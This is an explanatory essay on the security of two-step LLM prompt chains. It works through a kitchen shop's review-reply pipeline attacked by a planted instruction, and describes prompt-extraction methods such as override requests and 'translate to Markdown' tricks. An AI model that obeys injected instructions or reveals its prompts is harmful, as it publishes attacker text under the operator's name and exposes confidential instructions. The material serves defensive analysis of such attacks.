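# Two-Step Prompt Chains in LLM Applications and Their Security

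## Prompts, chains and prompt injection

A two-step prompt chain is software that calls a large language model (LLM) twice for one task and passes the text from the first call into the second. The first call might draft an email or a product description, and the second might shorten it, correct it or put it into a fixed format. Users normally see only the final text. The way LLMs take in text creates a security problem, because anyone who supplies part of the input may be able to steer the output, sometimes through both calls.

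An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far. An application built on an LLM usually adds its own text to the user's words. The developer writes a prompt template in advance, with one or more slots that the application fills at run time with content such as a customer's question or a web page. Simon Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) gives a very simple example, a translation service that attaches the user's sentence to a fixed line asking for Spanish. The fixed line is the template, and the user's sentence is the data joined to it by ordinary string concatenation.

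### One stream of text

In current interfaces, a developer passes the model a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" (the developer's standing instructions), "user" or "assistant". The software then flattens the list into a single string, with control tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it has. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a library that runs open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". OpenAI (2025) also ranks the roles in the format for its gpt-oss models. When instructions conflict, system takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and finally tool output, which is text returned by a search engine or other program.

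Developers train that ranking into the model. Nothing outside the model enforces it, and the model does not always follow it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured models' internal activations and found that style affects which role a model perceives more than the role label does. Text that sounds like a user's message registers as one even when it is labelled as tool output. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside text can also imitate the role markers themselves. Roles cannot help where a template puts the instruction and the data into the same message.

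### The chain in symbols

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) introduced chaining as a way to break a complex task into steps, each a separate run of an LLM, with the output of one or more steps used as input to the next. In its example, a chain rewrote blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation. One step listed the problems, another suggested remedies for each, and the last composed a friendly paragraph. In a study, 20 people worked with and without chaining on the same underlying model, and chaining gave the better result about 82% of the time. However, the participants could read and edit the text between steps, which nobody does in an automatic chain.

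A two-step chain looks like this:

y1 = M(p1, x)

y2 = M(p2, y1)

Here x is the input that comes from outside, such as a question or a document, and p1 is the first prompt, a template with a slot for x. M(p1, x) is the text that the model M returns when it is given p1 with x in the slot. That text is y1, the intermediate output. The second prompt, p2, has a slot for y1, and y2 is the final output. Each line is one stage. Usage of "chain" varies. Capitella, in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article from the security company WithSecure, calls each call a chain and the whole sequence "multi-chain". The two stages may run on different models, but a single M keeps the notation short. Models usually pick among likely tokens at random, so M is not strictly a function, and the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next.

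The comma in M(p1, x) is a little misleading. The template and data are separate variables in the application's code, but that distinction is gone by the time the text reaches the model.

Some chains show the second stage the original input again, a practice called re-grounding:

y2 = M(p2, y1, x)

A developer might also pass x directly to the second call so that the second stage can compare the draft with its source. This gives an attacker a direct route to y2. In the plain chain, x can affect y2 only through its effect on y1.

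### A shop that answers its reviews

Consider a kitchen shop whose website publishes a reply under every customer review. An application writes the replies and posts them without a member of staff reading them first. Its first prompt, p1, is:

```
You answer product reviews for a kitchen shop.
Write a polite public reply to the review below.
Respond to each point the customer makes.

Review: {review}
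```

Its second prompt, p2, is:

```
Edit the reply below. Keep it under 60 words and in
house style: warm, plain, no exclamation marks.
Return only the edited reply.

Reply: {draft}
```

Suppose a customer writes: "Boils fast and looks good, but the lid is stiff and it came two days late." This is x. The application puts it into the first template, and the model returns a draft, y1, along these lines:

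> Thank you for reviewing our kettle. We are glad that it boils quickly and that you like how it looks. We are sorry that the lid is stiff and that your parcel arrived two days late. If the lid doesn't loosen with use, you can write to our support team, who will be happy to help.

That is 72 words, so it is over the limit. The application puts the draft into the second template, and the model returns y2, which goes on the website:

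> Thanks for your review. We're glad the kettle boils fast and that you like its looks. We're sorry about the stiff lid and the late delivery. If the lid doesn't loosen, you can write to our support team and they'll help.

The second call never received the review. Everything it had to go on about the kettle came from the draft.

Suppose an attacker writes a review of a kettle and includes, among ordinary remarks, an instruction telling the model to put the word BANANA in its reply. The attack succeeds if BANANA appears in y2 on the public page. To get there, the word must enter the draft and then survive an edit meant to shorten and tidy the text. Such an edit is likely to cut a stray word even though it isn't intended as a security measure. BANANA stands in for more harmful text, such as a false promise of a refund or a link to a fraudulent site. It is also easy to search for, provided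 that the review doesn't otherwise mention bananas, since a reply might then repeat the word without any attack.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is the placing of text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of treating the text as data. Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a sentence submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the template included a warning that the sentence might contain a trick.

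Prompt injection was discovered before it was named. The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022) gives the same month in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*. Preamble called the flaw "command injection", as its researcher McHugh (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*.

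One of the first victims, the job site Remoteli.io, was much like the shop. It ran a GPT-3 bot that replied publicly to tweets about remote work. Within days of Goodside's post, Twitter users were making the bot repeat ridiculous phrases, and it shut down after hundreds of people had tried this, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

In all these cases the attacker typed the text into the application, which makes them direct prompt injection. A few months later, in February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone other than the person using the application. The attacker plants instructions where the application will later read them, such as on a web page that a search will retrieve or in an email that an assistant will process. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a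 web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser when it read the page.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect attacks by who the attacker is. A direct attack comes from the system's main user, who can send it queries, while an indirect attack comes from a third party who controls some resource that the model takes in, and often harms the main user. The review attack is indirect by this test, since the shop uses the reply tool and the reviewer only supplies a document. McHugh lists product reviews among the documents that can carry an injection. But the two kinds of attack can be hard to separate, because a reviewer who suspects a bot, types into its form and reads the answer is doing much the same thing as Remoteli.io's attackers.

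Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, which tries to get content that a model's safety training taught it to refuse. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines injection by its mechanism, as the attacker's text overriding the instructions of an application or a user. The difference matters to the shop because safety training doesn't stop a model from naming a fruit, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still answer BANANA.

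### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Applications use the SQL language to send commands to a database. Suppose an application looks up a customer by pasting a typed username between two quotation marks in a command. An attacker can type a "username" that closes the quotation early and adds another command, such as one that deletes a table. As in the shop example, the developer's instructions and a stranger's data end up in one string.

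Databases have a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database engine never treats the username as a command, whatever characters it contains. In the notation above, the comma still separates the command from the username when they reach the engine.

In 2022, Willison hoped for an LLM interface that took instructions in one parameter and data in another. OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injection through the input field still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but not how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, Willison thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible,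 to build on current architectures.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against the comparison with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison leads developers to expect a cure. An LLM has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view an LLM is "inherently confusable", so it is more sensible to limit the damage it can do when confused. McHugh uses the SQL analogy to describe attacks but not to work out how to stop them, which seems about right.

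Researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the network, so that data and instructions enter in different forms. This helps models separate the two and makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule them out, as a parameterised query does for SQL injection. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can, for practical purposes, be contained but not solved.

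### What the attacker can write, see and know

How much the shop has to fear depends on the attacker's position. The table sets out the simplest version.

| Item | Who writes it | Attacker's control | Can the attacker see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the review | The attacker | Complete | Yes |
| p1, first prompt | The developer | None | No |
| y1, the draft | The model | Only through x | No |
| p2, second prompt | The developer | None | No |
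| y2, the reply | The model | Only through y1 | Yes, on the website |

The attacker cannot touch the model's weights or the shop's code. NIST calls this position resource control.

The attacker's knowledge is harder to pin down. NIST grades it from white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, to black-box, where the attacker has almost none. For a chain, knowledge of the second prompt also matters. An attacker may not know that a second stage exists, may guess from the even length of the published replies that something is trimming them, or may have the prompt's exact wording, perhaps because the application revealed it. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker between these extremes, who knows what kind of system it is but not the text of its prompt.

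Capitella reports from professional security testing that the risk is often fairly low when a chatbot has no confidential data and no power to act, because only the attacker sees the output. The shop's application also lacks such data and powers, but it publishes its output. A successful attack puts the attacker's words under the shop's name, which embarrasses the shop and could mislead its customers if the text were more harmful than "BANANA". NIST would class this as an integrity violation, since the system produces what the attacker wants instead of what it was built to produce. Privacy would also be at risk if the developer added data such as the customer's order history to either template.

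All of this concerns a chain inside one application, and a chain is easy to mix up with a conversation. TechTarget's *What is prompt chaining?*, for one, uses the term both for automated sequences and for a person typing follow-up requests. In a conversation, the reply at turn t is

y_t = M(s, x1, y1, x2, y2, …, x_t)

where s is the system prompt, each x is a new message from the user and each y is the model's reply to it. An attacker in this position writes every x, reads every y and can adjust along the way, while the software sends the earlier turns back to the model each time. Some attacks depend on exactly that. NIST describes one called Crescendo, which opens with harmless-looking messages and works up to a jailbreak over several turns.

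The shop's attacker gets one message per run. The model's next instruction is the developer's p2, and only the draft carries over from the first call. The attacker can read the published reply and use what they learn to write another review, but the application keeps nothing from the earlier run. A success rate measured over a long conversation is therefore little help in predicting how often attacks on a chain succeed. Some applications combine a conversation with a chain, such as a chatbot that runs every message through two stages. Its attacker can build on the accumulated history and sees the new y2 after each attempt.

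## What the second prompt does and what it receives

The shop's second prompt shortens a reply and puts it into house style. Other applications use a later call for different work, such as finding faults in a draft or turning it into data for a program. That call's task determines what text it has to read and whether the model should treat the text as material to edit or as a request to carry out. The distinction is important if an attacker influenced the text.

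### Forms of refinement

The simplest use of a second prompt is polishing. The second call receives a complete draft with instructions about length, tone or grammar, and returns the same content, better written. The chaining example in *Agentic patterns*, a documentation page from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, begins with such a draft, marketing copy about whatever the user typed. A polishing call that receives only the draft can catch a clumsy sentence, but it has no source for checking factual claims. If the shop's first call wrongly promised a free replacement lid, the second would probably reword the promise without removing it.

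Critique followed by revision adds a call. A critic prompt, pc, produces a list of faults, f, and a revision prompt, pr, produces a new draft with those faults in view:

f = M(pc, x, y1)

y2 = M(pr, x, y1, f)

In the shop example, the critic could report that the draft reply is too long. To judge whether the reply addresses each of the customer's points, it would also need the review, which is why x appears in both lines.

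In other chains, refinement comes before generation. The first call turns what the user typed into a clearer or fuller request, and the second call carries it out. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at IBM that works this way. Users describe an IT task in plain language, and the system builds an automation for it. The first call classifies each request, rejects some, and rewrites the rest as structured commands with proper technical terms and hints about good practice. Later calls plan the automation and write it. The intermediate output in such a chain is an instruction that the model is meant to follow, whereas the shop's second prompt presents y1 as a text to edit, so obeying a command inside it would be a mistake.

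One call can summarise text for another to use later. An agent, meaning an LLM that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser, can fill its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The surrounding software can then condense the history so that the agent continues from a summary. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current Claude models, calls this compaction and suggests starting afresh from saved notes and files as an alternative. Either way, the later call depends on text that an earlier call wrote, possibly hours before and for a slightly different purpose, and the original may no longer be in the context window.

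The last common form is conversion to JSON, a text format made of named fields that ordinary programs can read. The developer defines a schema that specifies the fields and their allowed values, and the model fits the content into it. IBM's system stores its automations as JSON. Wrenn and colleagues compared two ways of producing these files, using six models, 29 real requests and eight runs of each combination. When one call wrote the whole file, 31.5% to 82.8% of runs gave a valid result, depending on the model. Splitting the writing across three calls raised that range to 74.1%–97.8%. Ordinary code checks each file against the schema and a list of real actions, and if simple fixes fail, a model writes a patch.

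A valid file doesn't necessarily do what the user asked. Wrenn and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the valid files did so. The model gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate of valid files, 97.8%, but satisfied only 6.9% of the requests, the lowest rate of any model. It often produced a file containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable. The best model satisfied 55.2%. Nobody attacked the system in this study, but a validity check could let BANANA through for the same reason. If the shop's second call returned JSON with a field named "reply", a schema that required only a string there would accept any words.

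### Self-Refine and the later evidence

The best-known version of critique and revision dates from March 2023, when Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned it into a general loop. A single model does all the work under three prompts, one each for drafting, feedback and revision. In their numbering the drafts start at y0:

y0 = M(p_gen, x)

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(p_refine, x, y0, fb_0, …, y_t, fb_t)

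Self-Refine's loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Each call includes the original input x, and by the last round the prompt also contains every earlier draft and critique.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses, which measured how often judges preferred them, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem in mathematics was the feedback, since ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Vague feedback also lowered scores considerably on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a passage to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific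 feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

Later the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found flaws in the early research on self-correction (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). Some studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. Without the correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two.

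Huang and colleagues also found fault with one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score on it from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the feedback prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Running the loop afterwards lowered the score to 75.1% and used seven calls. Some second prompts, then, mainly make up for a poor first prompt. The shop could put its 60-word limit into p1 and might find that it no longer needs p2.

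Tests on newer models also suggest that models have more trouble finding their faults than fixing them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist for a good answer. Models that had to find their own faults barely improved over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained 1.8 points. When the next prompt listed the checklist items the answer had missed, most of the large models ended above 90%.

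Feedback from another source helps if it is better than the model's own. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, found that self-feedback made every tested model worse. Feedback from a much larger model helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but a 1-billion-parameter version couldn't use it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) summarises earlier work on programming in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's draft. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a plausible reason: self-correction works badly when critic and writer share blind spots, and reflection cannot supply a fact that the model never had.

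By contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit critique step improved refinement in most settings. Adding one raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 55.6% to 58.0%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a second pass both repairs and spoils answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, tracked this in 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

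change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 17.4% of school mathematics questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, for a net gain of 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. Across Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

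The wording of the second prompt affects the balance between helpful and harmful changes. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the revision instruction on the reading questions, with the first answers held fixed. All five versions lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it the least, and wordings that pushed harder for a changed answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Most of this evidence concerns answers that are right or wrong, so we can learn little from it about whether the shop's edit makes a reply warmer. The shop's second prompt also sets an easier task than open-ended self-correction, because it lists the faults to look for (too long, too excited, off style). This makes it closer to RefineBench's guided condition. The prompt doesn't mention text that a stranger planted.

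### What developers recommend now

Advice on chaining has changed as models have improved. Anthropic's *chain prompts*, an older guidance page, advised developers to split a task into steps with one goal each, so that each step would get the model's full attention. It recommended passing results between prompts inside XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where text begins and ends. One of its examples was a chain for producing content that went from research to outlining, drafting, editing and formatting.

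*Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, makes a narrower case for chaining. According to Anthropic, current models handle most multistep reasoning internally, and explicit chaining remains useful when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular structure. The most common pattern the guide names is still draft, review, refine, with a separate call for each step so that the developer can log, evaluate or branch at any point. For one model, Claude Opus 5, it recommends deleting old instructions that tell the model to verify its work, because the model already does so and the extra instructions make it check too much. The argument for a second call has thus moved from output quality towards developer control. That should suit a security-minded developer, provided that a person or program examines y1 before it goes into the next template.

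Loops remain popular. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists the evaluator-optimizer, which repeatedly revises output based on an evaluator's comments, among the three patterns the company sees most often in production. The other two run tasks in a fixed order or in parallel. Willison's *building effective agents* describes a sample from Anthropic in which one prompt writes code and another reviews it, repeating until the code passes review.

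Google's advice puts more weight on dividing up the work. *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK*, written for users of its agent development kit, warns that a single agent with too many duties follows specific rules less well, and recommends separate roles such as a parser and a critic. In Google's tutorial *Build Multi-Agent Systems with ADK*, three LLM agents (a researcher, a screenwriter and a critic) work in a loop on a film plot. Their prompts read saved results through named slots such as {my_key?}, which do the same job as {draft} in the shop's template.

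### What the handover loses

y1 must contain everything the second call needs from the first. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automatically tuning the prompts of multi-step systems, points out that earlier steps often lack information about what will be useful to later steps. Prompts that look good separately can therefore work badly together, and a change to one prompt alters what the next step receives.

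Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a chain can lose in this way. They ran chains of three or four calls on mathematics problems under two conditions. In the strict condition, each call after the first saw only the previous call's output, and its prompt stated that the original problem was missing. In the full condition, every call also received the problem, under the heading "Original problem (for reference)". The model, the prompts for each stage and the limit on output length stayed the same. The decomposition tax is the difference between the two results:

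tax = accuracy with the original problem visible − accuracy without it

The study covered 21 open-weight models with between 1 and 24 billion parameters. It used two benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of a set of school problems. Each comparison used the same 200 problems under both conditions, so the results form pairs. These are four of the models on MATH-500, in the main chain of four calls:

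| Model | Problem hidden from later calls | Problem visible to every call | Tax, in points | One ordinary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

Gemma-3-12B had the largest tax in the main set of tests. Of the 20 models that ran the four-call chain, 17 had a tax distinguishable from zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. All four models in the table did better with one ordinary call than with the chain, even after re-grounding.

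Much of the loss came from the instruction to the first stage, which was to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". For example, a problem might say that a shop sold 12 kettles on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, and ask for the total. The list might be "12 kettles; find the total for two days", which isn't enough to solve the problem because it omits "twice as many". When Bu and colleagues added a request for "every relationship stated between them" to the instruction in a three-call chain, Gemma-3-12B's tax fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. The addition lowered the tax for all nine models they tested this way on MATH-500.

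Bu and colleagues also checked whether the full condition did better only because its prompts were longer. On GSM-Hard, they gave three models a placebo, a copy of the problem with all or all but one of its words blanked out, and accuracy didn't improve. Including half the problem barely helped.

It made a large difference which stage was re-grounded. In chains with a single lossy handover, where a stage condensed its input, Bu and colleagues re-grounded one stage at a time. Re-grounding the stage after the loss worked better than re-grounding the stage before it for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, re-grounding the earlier stage was slightly worse than doing nothing. This makes sense, since a stage that sees the problem but passes on too little does not help the next stage.

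In these mathematics pipelines, a later call has to finish solving a problem from another call's notes, whereas in a draft-and-polish chain like the shop's, the second call only has to edit a finished reply. The shop has no reason to expect a loss of 40 points, or even a loss measurable in the same way. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the figure to other kinds of task. On their one clean non-mathematical test, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these involved only two models. They also didn't test how well the strict chain could do if it used the full chain's extra tokens for more reasoning.

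The same mechanism applies to the shop. If the first draft left out the late delivery, the second call could not restore it, because only the review mentions the delivery and the second call doesn't receive the review. The risk of losing details would be greater if the first call listed the review's topics and the second wrote the reply. A list of topics such as "lid" and "delivery" would leave out that the lid was stiff and the parcel was late.

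### The price of re-grounding

The obvious fix is to show the second call the review again. This gives the second call the information it was missing, but also exposes that call to untrusted text again. This security consequence is an inference from how chains work, because Bu and colleagues measured accuracy and ran no attacks.

In the plain chain, the attack fails if the first call ignores the planted instruction and leaves BANANA out of the draft. With re-grounding, the second call also reads the instruction in the attacker's own words and may follow it even if the draft is clean, so the attacker gets a second attempt in the same run. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each route worked 5% of the time and the two were independent, the attack would succeed in almost 10% of runs. The routes are unlikely to be independent when the same model reads the same review twice, but the overall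 chance of success cannot be lower than that of the more successful route unless re-grounding also makes the second call better at removing the word.

A model that can compare the draft with the review has more evidence for judging anything that looks odd, which is one reason to use second prompts as checks. But the comparison may also mislead it. Because the review contains the word BANANA, a second call that checks whether everything in the draft has a basis in the review will find a basis for that word.

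Restoring the original input helps accuracy most right after a step that condenses heavily. Such a step is also likely to drop a stray instruction along with the useful detail, so restoring the original there undoes the most accidental filtering. An excerpt may not be a good compromise, since seeing half the problem barely helped the mathematics chains. Self-Refine goes furthest in restoring the original, showing the model the input x at every feedback and revision step.

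A better instruction to the first call may be a simpler fix. Asking for relationships to be kept recovered most of Gemma-3-12B's loss in the three-call chain, without showing later calls the original. The shop could similarly tell the first call to keep each complaint together with its details. The second call would then have the facts it needs without seeing the reviewer's raw text. An attacker could still influence the second call indirectly through y1, because the model that writes y1 has read the whole review. Designs that isolate untrusted text take this separation much further.

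### Trust inheritance

Even if the second call never receives the review, the review can still affect the draft, y1. The draft combines material from the developer's instructions, the model and a stranger's review, and nothing in the text marks which parts came from which source. The shop's second template nevertheless introduces y1 with the word "Reply", which suggests that the shop wrote it. If the first call has worked BANANA into a polite sentence about kettles, the second call receives that sentence with no sign that the review influenced it.

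*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases in which a later component accepts an earlier component's output without an independent check. A fault in one component can then affect everything after it. This acceptance can occur in the software, if the code passes y1 on without examining it, or in the model's behaviour, if the model treats y1 as more authoritative than the text it came from. The shop's application has the first kind because its code passes y1 on unexamined, and whether it also has the second depends on the model.

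Schwarz catalogues 41 risk patterns and groups them by mechanism rather than by an attack's wording or the channel it arrives through. In one recurring mechanism, a model decodes or infers something from its input and then treats its own interpretation as authorised. Schwarz also warns that cached material can re-enter processing without a fresh check, and so can an agent's summaries, which may outlast the document that first influenced them.

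The evidence behind the catalogue is limited. Schwarz, the sole author, collected the measurements between 20 August and 10 September 2025, in text-only sessions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model and a small Microsoft model run locally. All of these are well behind current models. Schwarz could observe only what the models wrote, not the internal workings of the providers' systems, and didn't connect the outputs to other tools or systems. The study therefore provides a useful name and a list of things to look for, but no estimate of how often a second call in a working chain accepts a planted instruction from the first.

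Schwarz's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on such an estimate, is that decoded or transformed text should stay untrusted until something explicitly reclassifies it, and that the system should record where each piece came from. The shop would then treat the draft with the same suspicion as the review, even though its own software produced the draft. Schwarz outlines a set of controls along these lines, called Countermind, but had not tested them when the study appeared.

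## How an attacker learns the second prompt

An attacker who can talk to a model directly and keep trying can usually get it to reveal what is in its prompt. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) wrote a system prompt that contained a random 16-character code and told the model never to reveal it. They gave this prompt to models from a catalogue of 363. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and succeeded with 296. Another 50 were still pending when the study appeared, and the team had discarded 17.

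In that test, the attacker wrote to a model and read the same model's answer, but the shop's reviewer writes only to the first call and reads only the second call's answer.

Suppose a review contains a request for the model to repeat its instructions. If the first call follows the request, the draft contains p1, and the second call edits that draft into a warm reply of under 60 words. Some of p1 may survive the edit, but none of p2 appears, because the second call never received the request. To learn p2, the attacker needs the first call to behave more oddly and copy the request itself into the draft. The second call must then follow that request, even though its template presents the draft as a reply to edit.

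The attacker does have an advantage at the last stage, because the second call's output goes straight onto the website, with no later call to edit it. The shop's second prompt is also only 24 words long, so a full copy would fit within the length limit it sets.

### Prompts that ship with the software

An attacker can sometimes find prompts in a product's files without querying a model. In August 2024, a Reddit user called devanxd2000 found what looked like the prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in a system folder of a test version of macOS. Willison's *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (2024) gives the folder's location and the text of one prompt for answering email. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) prints that prompt and another for the same task.

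In one of the two prompts, the model receives an email and a short snippet of a reply, and must return the questions explicitly asked in the email, each with a few possible answers, in JSON. Questions are limited to eight words and answers to about two. In the other, the model receives an email, a draft reply and a set of questions with their answers, and must work the answers into the draft in no more than 50 words. MacRumors attributes the second prompt to Writing Tools, a separate feature, but Apple stored it under a name ending in "MailReplyLongFormRewrite", so it almost certainly belongs to Mail.

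The two prompts fit together as a chain. The question-finding prompt explains that the recipient of the email will select the answers, and that this will reduce hallucination when the reply is drafted. The rewriting prompt expects questions with answers. Apple's own description of the feature, which 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence prompts found in the Mac beta* quotes, has the same order: the software identifies questions, the user taps on answers, and a reply appears. In symbols:

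q = M(p_ask, m, s)

y2 = M(p_rewrite, m, d, q, a)

Here m is the email, s the snippet, q the list of questions with possible answers, a the user's choices and d the draft. The rewriting prompt describes the draft only as based on the snippet, so a third model call probably writes the draft. The order of the steps is inferred from the wording, since none of these accounts includes a trace of the calls as the program ran.

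Unlike the shop's chain, Apple's has a person act between the calls, and its rewriting call receives the original email again. A stranger who sends an email can therefore put text directly into the second prompt, and after August 2024 could do so knowing the template word for word. The stored text included placeholders for the control tokens that open the system message and end the turn. Willison thought the prompts looked susceptible to injection, and a developer soon used the files in a working attack.

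Other programs that run on users' own computers have the same weakness. Piebald AI recovered prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by decompiling its installable package. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these prompts in *Just Ask* to check the ones they had extracted through conversation. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are also coding assistants, are open source, so anyone can read their prompts in the code.

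Default templates can reveal part of a prompt even when the developer publishes nothing. CrewAI, a framework for building applications out of several LLM agents, has a standard wrapper for handing work from one agent to the next, which Wang, Wang and colleagues reproduce in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). The wrapper states that the agent will receive other agents' results, then has one slot for the developer's instruction and one for the previous output. An attacker who correctly guesses that an application uses CrewAI knows everything about this part of the prompt except the developer's instruction. Researchers have also designed an attack using the default agent templates that Amazon prints in the documentation for its Bedrock cloud service.

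The shop wrote its own templates and keeps them on its server, so its attacker has to learn p2 from the application's behaviour.

### Prompts that the application repeats

In December 2022, the software company Notion was testing AI writing features in its document editor. The blogger swyx got access and tried to recover the prompt behind every feature. The account is in Latent Space's *Reverse Prompt Engineering for Fun and (no) Profit*. Willison (2022) linked to it on 28 December in a blog entry of the same title.

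A plain request to ignore the earlier text and state the instructions produced only a paraphrase. For the feature "Help me write", swyx then gave the model a small task before the request, which produced a passage about the output format. Asking the model to "translate" the text from English into English, and later into Markdown, a formatting notation, produced a different passage, describing the model's role as an assistant and what it should write. Swyx joined the two passages, putting the role first and the format second because other prompts circulating at the time had that order.

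These methods did not work on the brainstorming feature. By then swyx could guess how its prompt began and ended, because the other prompts were so alike, and when given both guesses, the model filled in the middle. Notion's desktop program was a web page running inside a version of the Chrome browser, so swyx could also open the browser's network panel, which showed that another feature sent the page title, the text before the cursor and the rest of the page. This revealed what filled the slots in the prompt template, but not the template itself.

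swyx opens the post by announcing the complete source prompts of every feature, but calls them an educated guess in a footnote. A Hacker News reader tried one of the recovered prompts in ChatGPT and considered it verified, but this could only show that the prompt did the job, not that it matched the original. A Notion employee gave better evidence in a comment on the prompt for finding action items, saying that some of swyx's text was verbatim, some was in the wrong order, some was invented, and a good deal was missing.

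Each feature seems to have had one prompt, and swyx could write directly to it. A user could also write directly to a second prompt if an application offered its refining step as a separate feature. For example, a user who can paste any text into a "shorten this" feature controls everything the shortening prompt receives and doesn't need to go through a first call.

Developers rarely comment on leaks as Notion's employee did. In *RepeatLeakage*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for evidence in how models repeat text. They added noise to a model's internal representation of a noun in sentences such as "The capital of France is", then had the model complete or repeat the sentence. On one set of facts, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 92% to 40% when completing sentences, but only from 75% to 69% when repeating them. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model asked to repeat its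 prompt copies from its input, so the result can be trusted. But they scored only the first repeated token, and they never added noise to that token. The experiment also gives an attacker no way to tell whether a particular answer is repeated or invented.

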